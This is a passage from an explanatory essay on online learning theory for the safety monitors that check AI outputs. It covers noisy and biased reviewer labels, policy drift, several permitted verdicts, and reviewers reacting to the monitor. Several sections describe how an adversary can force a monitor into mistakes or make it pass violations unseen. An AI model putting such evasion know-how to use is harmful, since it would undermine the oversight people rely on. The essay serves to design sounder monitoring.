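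Many of these recorded mistakes may not be true mistakes. A recorded mistake is a disagreement with the label, while a true mistake is a disagreement with the true rule. In round 1 of the opening table, the monitor flagged a violation, but the label was wrong, so the flag was recorded as a false alarm. In round 2, the monitor passed a violation, which was both a recorded and a true mistake. The two counts are the same when every label follows the true rule.

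### Random errors in the labels

If labels are wrong at random, a learner can make far fewer true mistakes than its reviewers do. Ben-David and colleagues assume that the true rule is in the class and that each label is wrong independently with probability at most $\gamma$, which has to be below one half. They prove that randomised weighted majority then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true mistakes}] \le \frac{\ln N}{1-2\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)}},$$

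however many items arrive.

To see why, compare the true rule with a false one. When the two agree on an item, the label affects both weights equally. When they differ, a correct label multiplies the false rule's weight by $\beta$, while a wrong label multiplies the true rule's weight by $\beta$. The false rule's weight relative to the true rule's therefore changes by a factor of $\beta$ with probability $1-\gamma$ and by $1/\beta$ with probability $\gamma$. Setting $\beta = \sqrt{\gamma/(1-\gamma)}$ makes the average factor

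$$c = (1-\gamma)\beta + \frac{\gamma}{\beta} = 2\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)},$$

which is below 1 whenever $\gamma$ is below one half. For $\gamma = 14.6\%$ it is 0.71. After the two rules have differed on 20 items, the false rule's relative weight averages about one thousandth of what it was.

Let $R$ be the total weight of the false rules divided by the weight of the true rule. If the learner has a chance $p$ of making a true mistake on the next item, rules with a share $p$ of the weight disagree with the true rule on it. The label reduces $1+R$ by at least a fraction $(1-c)p$ on average, so $\ln(1+R)$ falls by at least $(1-c)p$ on average. This logarithm starts at $\ln N$ and can't go below zero, so the chances of a true mistake add up to at most $\ln N/(1-c)$, which is the bound above.

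The next table gives the results for 1,024 cut-offs.

| Chance that a label is wrong | Wrong labels in 10,000 | Limit on expected true mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 9 |
| 5% | 500 | 12 |
| 14.6% | 1,464 | 24 |
| 25% | 2,500 | 52 |
| 40% | 4,000 | 343 |

With 14.6% of labels wrong, the monitor makes at most 24 true mistakes on average, whether there are 10,000 items or a million. Its recorded mistakes still grow in proportion to the number of items, so a developer who looked only at recorded accuracy would see a monitor that was wrong about 15% of the time and never got much better.

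The guarantee is weaker for infinite classes, because the number of experts depends on the length of the run, $T$. For $d = 10$ and $\gamma = 14.6\%$, the limit rises from 263 true mistakes over 10,000 items to 420 over a million. For some infinite classes, growth in proportion to $\ln T$ is unavoidable.

Noise can also make an easy class harder to learn. When an intruder controls exactly one of 1,023 accounts and every label is correct, a learner needs only one mistake to find that account. When labels contain random errors, a single "unsafe" label no longer proves that the intruder controls the account. Ben-David and colleagues show that for classes like this, an adversary can make the number of true mistakes grow with the logarithm of the number of accounts.

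### Errors that labellers share

The random-noise result requires each label to be more likely right than wrong, which a low average error rate doesn't guarantee. Suppose the true cut-off is 500, but reviewers wrongly label items scoring from 500 to 599 as safe 60% of the time. On all other items they are wrong 5% of the time. If a tenth of the items fall in the disputed range, the overall error rate is 10.5%, lower than the 14.6% in the previous example.

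Of 10,000 items, 1,000 are in the disputed range. A cut-off at 500 contradicts about 600 of their labels, and a cut-off at 600 contradicts about 400. The two cut-offs agree everywhere else, so the wrong one, 600, fits the labels better. A learner with low regret must eventually do about as well as the cut-off at 600, and it can do so by passing nearly every violation in the disputed range. If reviewers called those items safe only 40% of the time, the same learner would settle on the true cut-off of 500.

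The problem is hardest to notice when reviewers agree perfectly. If they all use 600 as the cut-off, a learner that fits their labels misses about 1,000 violations in every 10,000 items, but its record shows no mistakes. More labels from the same reviewers only reinforce the wrong rule.

Real labels can have this kind of one-sided error. If the safety expert for the DICES dataset was right, the raters' majority label was wrongly "safe" on 30% of the conversations. A monitor trained on the raters' labels would then learn to pass those conversations, as far as its class of rules allows.

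Developers can sometimes correct a bias if they know its form. In *Robust Online Classification*, Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2023) let the chance of each label depend on the item and on the true verdict. Their results depend on whether the labels on an item would follow a different pattern if it were safe than if it were unsafe.

Suppose reviewers label violations unsafe only 30% of the time, because most are subtle, and label safe items unsafe 5% of the time. A learner that tries to match the labels would pass everything. But an "unsafe" label is six times as likely on a violation as on a safe item, and a learner that knows these rates can use that difference. For a finite class, Wu and colleagues prove that the expected number of true mistakes is at most $16\ln N/g$, where $g$ measures the gap between the two label patterns. Here

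$$g = (0.30-0.05)^2 + (0.70-0.95)^2 = 0.125,$$

so with 1,024 cut-offs the learner makes at most about 890 true mistakes, however long the run.

This correction fails if reviewers treat some violations exactly as they treat safe items. The gap is then zero on those items, and their labels contain no information about the true verdict. The learner also generally needs to be given the possible label patterns, and it can't infer them from the biased labels alone.

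The developers therefore need some labels from a source that doesn't share the bias, such as specialists who investigate each item fully. If all the reviewers miss the same tenth of items, a random audit of 30 items has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. For an error that affects one item in a thousand, the audit would need about 3,000 items to have a similar chance.

### When the true rule isn't in the class

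A learner can also fail with perfect labels if its class does not contain the true rule. Suppose messages to people outside the company are unsafe from a score of 300, and internal messages are unsafe from 700. The monitor's class contains only single cut-offs, which ignore the recipient. If half the messages are internal and all scores are equally common, any cut-off between 300 and 700 misclassifies about 1,955 messages in 10,000, because it is wrong about either the internal messages or the external ones at each score from 300 to 699.

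A learner with zero regret would still make those 1,955 mistakes, and the regret bound of 186 allows up to 2,141. Unlike the mistakes caused by wrong labels, all of these are real. The random-noise theorem doesn't apply here, because it requires the true rule to be in the class.

If the monitor can see who will receive each message, the developers can give it a separate cut-off for each kind of recipient. The new class has 1,024² rules and contains the true one. The bound on regret rises from 186 to 263, but the best rule now makes no mistakes, so the bound on total mistakes falls from 2,141 to 263.

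A still larger class can undo this gain. Suppose the developers allow any verdict for each combination of score and recipient. The class still contains the true rule, but the class has $2^{2{,}046}$ rules, and the same formula gives a bound of 2,663 mistakes in 10,000 items. This guarantee is worse than the original class's, which didn't contain the true rule.

Developers who can't tell which class of rules is right can run a learner for each class and apply weighted majority to the learners instead of to individual rules. Littlestone and Warmuth designed the method with this use in mind. If the best of eight learners makes 300 mistakes, the randomised version makes at most about 337 on average. Trying several classes therefore adds few mistakes, but the developers have to run all the learners at once.

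These guarantees don't help if the monitor can't see the recipient. If an attacker sends each message that scores 500 twice, once to a colleague and once to an outsider, every rule the monitor could use is wrong about half of these messages. A learner that matches the best of these rules has zero regret, even though it is also wrong about half of them.

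## What if the rule changes, or more than one verdict is acceptable?

Regret compares a learner with the best single rule for the whole run. If a company moves its cut-off from 500 to 400 halfway through, no single cut-off fits the labels from both halves, even if the reviewers make no errors. It is fairer to compare the learner with whichever rule was in force at each point.

Suppose the company replaces its rule $S$ times, and the hypothesis class has Littlestone dimension $L$. An adversary can walk down the mistake tree, force $L$ mistakes, wait for the next revision and start again from the root. If the new rule can be any rule in the class, the old labels don't limit what the adversary can do. It can therefore force

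$$(S+1)L$$

mistakes in total. With six policy revisions and the severity score, that is 70.

A learner that hears about each revision can match this figure by discarding its old labels and starting afresh. Often it can do better, because a revision rarely changes everything. A monitor with separate cut-offs for twelve categories of harm risks 120 new mistakes if it resets all of them, but only ten if it resets the one category that the company revised. If each revision moves a single cut-off by at most 31 levels, the learner can keep every cut-off within 31 levels of those that were still possible. Each revision then multiplies the number of candidates by at most 63, and each mistake still halves it, so

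$$2^M \le 1{,}024 \times 63^6.$$

That allows at most 45 mistakes instead of 70.

### Revisions that nobody announces

If every label follows the rule in force, keeping the changes secret adds few mistakes. Halving with restarts eliminates every cut-off only if the rule has changed since the last restart, so it restarts at most six times and makes at most 76 mistakes.

Wrong labels increase the number of mistakes a learner can make if it restarts after each apparent rule change, because it can't distinguish a reviewer's error from a new policy. With six revisions and 20 wrong labels, the same argument gives a bound of at most 26 restarts and 296 mistakes.

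Weighted majority handles wrong labels well but adapts slowly when the rule changes. Suppose the cut-off is 500, and reviewers label 200 items that score from 400 to 499, all safe. A learner that halves a rule's weight after each contradiction will have reduced the weight of the cut-off at 400 to $2^{-200}$. If the company then adopts 400 as its cut-off, the monitor will keep missing most violations in that range until the cut-off at 500 has also contradicted about 200 labels. This delay grows with the length of time the old policy was in force.

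*Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) solves this problem with a method called fixed share. After the usual update, the learner takes a small fixed share of each rule's weight and divides it equally among the other rules. If the share is 0.06%, which suits about six revisions in 10,000 items, no rule's weight falls much below 1/1,700,000 of the total. The cut-off at 400 then needs only about 21 labels, instead of 200, to overtake the cut-off at 500.

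To see what tracking costs, imagine one expert for every possible schedule of cut-offs with six revisions in 10,000 items. A schedule specifies seven cut-offs and the six rounds in which they change, so there are about

$$1{,}024^7 \times \binom{9{,}999}{6} \approx 10^{42}$$

schedules. Regret depends on the logarithm of this number, and the formula from the previous section, $\sqrt{\tfrac12 T\ln N}$, gives a bound of about 700 against the best schedule. Fixed share achieves nearly the same bound with only 1,024 weights. For comparison, the bound against a single fixed cut-off is 186.

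About half of the logarithm comes from the choice of cut-offs and half from the timing of the revisions. Announcing each revision removes the timing half and lowers the bound to about 490. Herbster and Warmuth's general result has the same two parts. For $k$ changes among $n$ experts over $\ell$ rounds, and for suitable measures of error, the learner's extra error is at most of order

$$k\log n + k\log(\ell/k).$$

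Monitors that weigh many features need similar changes. Winnow can't raise a weight that has dropped to 0, so it may never learn to flag a feature that a new policy makes unsafe. In *Tracking the best disjunction*, Auer and Warmuth adapt Winnow to changing rules and measure the change by how many features the policy adds or removes. In *Tracking the Best Linear Predictor*, Herbster and Warmuth (2001) bring a linear predictor's weights back into a bounded region after each round, because a long weight vector would need many corrections to change direction.

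### Slow drift

A rule can also change gradually, as when a reviewer becomes stricter over time. Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, study randomly drawn items and a rule whose verdicts change on at most a share $\Delta$ of items between rounds. Their learner looks only at the most recent labels and uses the rule that contradicts the fewest of them.

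The learner has to balance two sources of error when choosing $m$, the number of labels it looks at. Too few labels don't identify the rule, which causes an error rate of roughly $d/m$ for a class of VC dimension $d$. If $m$ is too large, the oldest labels follow a rule that has since moved by up to $m\Delta$. The two errors balance when $m$ is about $\sqrt{d/\Delta}$, for an error rate of about $\sqrt{d\Delta}$, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

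If a cut-off moves past one item in 10,000 each round, the learner should use about the last 100 labels and will be wrong about 1% of the time. A longer run doesn't lower this error rate, so mistakes keep accumulating for as long as a company's standard drifts at a steady rate. The total number of mistakes is limited if the company instead replaces its cut-off six times and then leaves it alone.

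A learner can tolerate much less drift when the rule is more complex. Helmbold and Long prove that no algorithm for learning linear classifiers with $d$ weights can keep its error rate at $\varepsilon$ if the drift exceeds a constant times $\varepsilon^2/d$. If we ignore the constant, a linear probe with 4,096 weights can keep its error rate at 1% only if the rule changes its verdict on no more than one item in 41 million per round.

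These results assume that items are random. Suppose instead that an attacker sends an item with a score of 500 every round, while the cut-off moves back and forth between 500 and 501. Each move changes the verdict on only one of 1,023 levels, but if the moves always contradict the monitor's prediction, the monitor is wrong every round.

### When the rule changes too often

The bound of $(S+1)L$ becomes useless once it reaches the number of items. For the severity score, this happens when the company revises its rule every ten items. If the company revises it every 1,000 items, an adversary can still force mistakes on 1% of them. A monitor that checks a million actions a day could easily handle monthly revisions, as long as reviewers label enough of those actions.

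An adversary can force more mistakes on a flexible model. If a network can fit any labels on 100,000 items, and each of six revisions to the rule may change all of those labels, the adversary can force at least 700,000 mistakes.

Helmbold and Long describe an extreme case in which a coin toss decides in each round whether everything is safe or everything is unsafe, so no learner can expect to be right more than half the time. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015) covers a simple class, lines through the centre of a circle with items spread evenly around it. It shows that a learner can bring its average error rate down to zero for this class if and only if the average drift per round also falls to zero.

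### Rules that permit several verdicts

Two reviewers can give different labels to the same item without either being wrong, because a policy may leave them some discretion. Kosoy (2026), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studies rules that assign each item a set of permitted verdicts. The learner also predicts a set, and then sees the one verdict that a reviewer chose. If $h^*(x)$ is the set that the true rule permits, $\alpha$ the learner's prediction and $y$ the observed verdict, the prediction is correct when

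$$y \in \alpha \subseteq h^*(x).$$

The prediction must include the reviewer's choice and nothing that the rule forbids. For example, a moderation policy might let reviewers either leave an insult up or warn its author, but require them to remove threats.

| Item | Permitted verdicts | Prediction | Reviewer's verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | leave up, warn | leave up, warn | warn | correct |
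| Insult | leave up, warn | warn | warn | correct |
| Insult | leave up, warn | leave up | warn | mistake: omits the reviewer's verdict |
| Threat | remove | remove | remove | correct |
| Threat | remove | warn, remove | remove | mistake: includes a forbidden verdict |

The learner detects its mistake on the insult but not the one on the threat. For the threat, it predicted "warn" or "remove" and received "remove" as feedback, which doesn't show that a warning would have broken the policy.

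Kosoy proves that the best possible number of mistakes over $N$ rounds grows at one of three rates, and that two dimensions determine which rate applies. The ordinary Littlestone dimension treats each permitted set as a single label, as if reviewers revealed the whole set every time. The ambiguous Littlestone dimension measures how many mistakes an adversary can force when the learner sees only one permitted verdict.

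- If both dimensions are finite, the number of mistakes stays below a constant, which is the ambiguous Littlestone dimension.
- If only the ordinary dimension is finite, mistakes grow roughly like $\sqrt N$.
- If both are infinite, mistakes grow in proportion to $N$.

The two dimensions can differ widely. Suppose reviewers may always flag an item but may pass it only if it scores below an unknown cut-off. If they revealed every acceptable verdict for each item, ten mistakes would be enough to find the cut-off. If they reveal only their own verdict, an adversary can force 1,023 mistakes over a long enough run, because a flag doesn't show whether passing the item would also have been acceptable.

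A monitor that gets labels only for the items it flags faces the same difficulty. Kosoy proves that deterministic learners have the same best mistake bound in both problems. For shorter runs, she gives an algorithm that makes at most about 750 mistakes on this example over 10,000 rounds.

The theory assumes that reviewers never give a forbidden verdict. A single forbidden verdict can eliminate the true rule, and Kosoy writes that her preliminary attempts to relax the assumption suggest that classical methods don't apply.

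The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, helped fund the work, which is part of Kosoy's wider effort to build learning algorithms with provable safety guarantees. She hopes a learner could assemble a model of the world from parts that each describe some things and leave others open. So far she has had little success turning the framework into fast algorithms that do this.

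### Giving one acceptable answer

A chatbot needs to know only one acceptable reply to a prompt. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) lets the learner give a single answer and counts a mistake only if that answer is unacceptable. In the example where reviewers may always flag, such a learner can flag everything and never make a mistake, but it would be useless as a monitor. The paper proves that a learner can avoid all mistakes exactly when every item has some answer that all the candidate rules permit.

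They compare three kinds of feedback. The learner may see one acceptable answer, as in training data that pairs each prompt with one good reply. It may also find out whether its own answer was acceptable, as when a user rates a reply. Or it may see the full set of acceptable answers.

If one of $N$ rules gives the exact set of acceptable answers every time, $\log_2 N$ mistakes are enough with any of the three. This is surprising for the weakest feedback, because the learner never finds out which of its answers were wrong. Pour and colleagues credit the bound to earlier work by Joshi and colleagues, and a short argument proves it:

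1. Every rule starts with a weight of 1. The learner gives the answer whose supporting rules, meaning those that permit it, have the largest total weight.
2. When an acceptable answer appears, the learner discards the rules that forbid it. Among the rest, it doubles the weight of every rule that forbids the learner's own answer.
3. The rules that permit the learner's answer weighed at least as much as those that permit the answer it was shown. The doubling therefore adds no more weight than the discarding removes, and the total never exceeds $N$.
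4. The true rule is never discarded, and its weight doubles with every mistake. After $M$ mistakes its weight is $2^M$, so $2^M \le N$.

The learner gives more weight to the rules it would have violated most, which is the reverse of what weighted majority does. Kosoy's algorithm for the $\sqrt N$ case does the same.

This bound helps with the two reviewers from earlier, whose cut-offs are 480 and 520. Suppose the company accepts either verdict on items that score from 480 to 519. A rule of this form has a lower limit, below which reviewers must pass an item, and an upper limit, at or above which they must flag it. There are 524,800 such rules, so the learner makes at most 19 mistakes. An attacker who sends only disputed items can no longer force as many errors as they like, because the company accepts both verdicts on those items. However, this also allows the monitor to pass every disputed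 item.

When no rule always gives the right set, the three kinds of feedback lead to very different results. Pour and colleagues consider a prompt with three possible answers and a class of three rules, each forbidding a different answer. The table gives the regret over 90,000 rounds, counting a rule as wrong whenever its set differs from the acceptable set.

| What the learner sees | Regret over 90,000 rounds |
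|---|---|
| One acceptable answer | at least 10,000 |
| One acceptable answer, and whether its own was acceptable | at most of order 1,800 |
| All acceptable answers | at most 1.6 |

With the weakest feedback, the adversary shows answers at random and decides only afterwards which others were acceptable, based on the learner's habits. If the learner is told whether its own answers were acceptable, the adversary can't postpone that decision. A company that trains a model only on good replies therefore has a reason to also collect ratings of the model's own replies.

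*Partial Feedback Online Learning* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that each give one verdict per item, as individual reviewers do. A verdict is acceptable if any rule in some fixed group would give it. The learner sees one acceptable verdict but not which rule produced it. A "pass" label doesn't rule out the rule that flags everything, because the group may contain both that rule and one that passes the item. The method therefore eliminates whole groups of rules instead of single rules. Its simplest bound is large, at 637 mistakes for ten rules, but doesn't grow with the length of the run. If no fixed group would produce exactly the acceptable verdicts, then even with only two rules, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

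*Online Learning with Set-valued Feedback* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2024) also uses rules that give one verdict, but the learner sees the whole set of acceptable verdicts after each prediction. A rule fits if its verdict is always in the set. The paper defines a Set Littlestone dimension, which gives the exact best mistake bound for deterministic learners when some rule fits, and its optimal algorithm extends Littlestone's. If no rule fits, a learner can still achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, provided this dimension and the number of possible verdicts are both finite.

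### Which inconsistencies do these models absorb?

Announced policy revisions fit the theory best. The company knows the dates, so it can reset the affected part of the monitor or include the policy version in each item. Reviewers have to adopt the new policy on the same day, or the labels around each revision will mix two rules.

Disagreement between raters fits the setting with several acceptable verdicts if the policy permits each of the conflicting verdicts, which the mathematics can't establish. Suppose the company accepts both verdicts on the 30% of DICES conversations that the safety expert called unsafe but the majority of raters did not. A monitor that passes them all then counts as making no mistakes on them, but if the expert was right, it has missed every violation among them. Someone has to decide which disagreements reflect discretion and which reflect error before the learner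 can benefit from the distinction.

Random slips by reviewers fit less well with the bounds for rules with several permitted verdicts, because those bounds assume that reviewers never give a forbidden verdict. A tired reviewer who approves a threat breaks that assumption. A company could widen the permitted sets to cover such slips, but then a monitor that approved the threat would also count as correct.

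### Labels that react to the learner

People sometimes change their criteria because of what they see the learner do. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed this criteria drift. A different model would have produced different outputs, which might have led the same person to different criteria.

A reviewer can react to the monitor's output and still follow a fixed rule. Suppose a reviewer becomes more lenient after many alarms, and the cut-off depends only on how many of the last ten items the monitor flagged. Developers can add that number to each item. The learner then has to find 11 cut-offs, one for each number from 0 to 10, and makes at most 110 mistakes. Littlestone's theorem still applies because it holds even when the items depend on the learner's past predictions.

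If the reaction has no such fixed form, the $(S+1)L$ bound still holds, but $S$ depends partly on the learner. A reward model that pushes a language model towards unfamiliar outputs may cause its judges to revise their criteria more often, and each revision allows up to $L$ further mistakes. Stating the bound in advance therefore requires predicting how the judges will respond.

Reactions to the current prediction are worse. A reviewer who always overrules the monitor makes it wrong every time, and one who always agrees with it gives it no information. Randomizing the predictions helps only if the reviewer chooses the label before the prediction is drawn. An inspection problem illustrates a result that Raman and colleagues prove for that case. Each night for 10,000 nights, an inspector checks one of 10,001 servers for signs of an intruder, who can clean one server beforehand. If the intruder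 can predict the inspector's choice, the inspection fails every night, even though at least one server was never cleaned and checking it would have worked every time. Raman and colleagues' random learner picks at random, with equal probability, from 10,000 of the servers and fails once on average over the whole period. A reviewer who reads the monitor's verdict before giving a label reacts after the draw, so randomizing no longer protects the monitor.

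Regret also loses much of its meaning when labels depend on the learner's earlier behaviour. Suppose a monitor raises so many alarms in its first week that reviewers begin to label items scoring from 500 to 599 safe. In hindsight, a cut-off of 600 fits the labels best. But if the monitor had used a cut-off of 500 from the start, it would have raised fewer alarms, and the reviewers might have kept labelling those items unsafe. A learner with low regret moves towards 600 because regret is measured on the labels that its own early behaviour produced.

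The newer theories don't remove this problem. Pour and colleagues assume that the adversary chooses the acceptable answers before seeing the learner's current answer, and Helmbold and Long assume that the whole sequence of rules is fixed before any items arrive. Developers can bring their labels closer to these assumptions by hiding the monitor's verdicts from reviewers and letting them change the written criteria only on set dates. With six such dates, reviewers would make six announced revisions instead of reacting continuously, and the monitor would make at most 70 mistakes on the severity score. Between the dates, however, reviewers would have to apply criteria they might no longer believe in.
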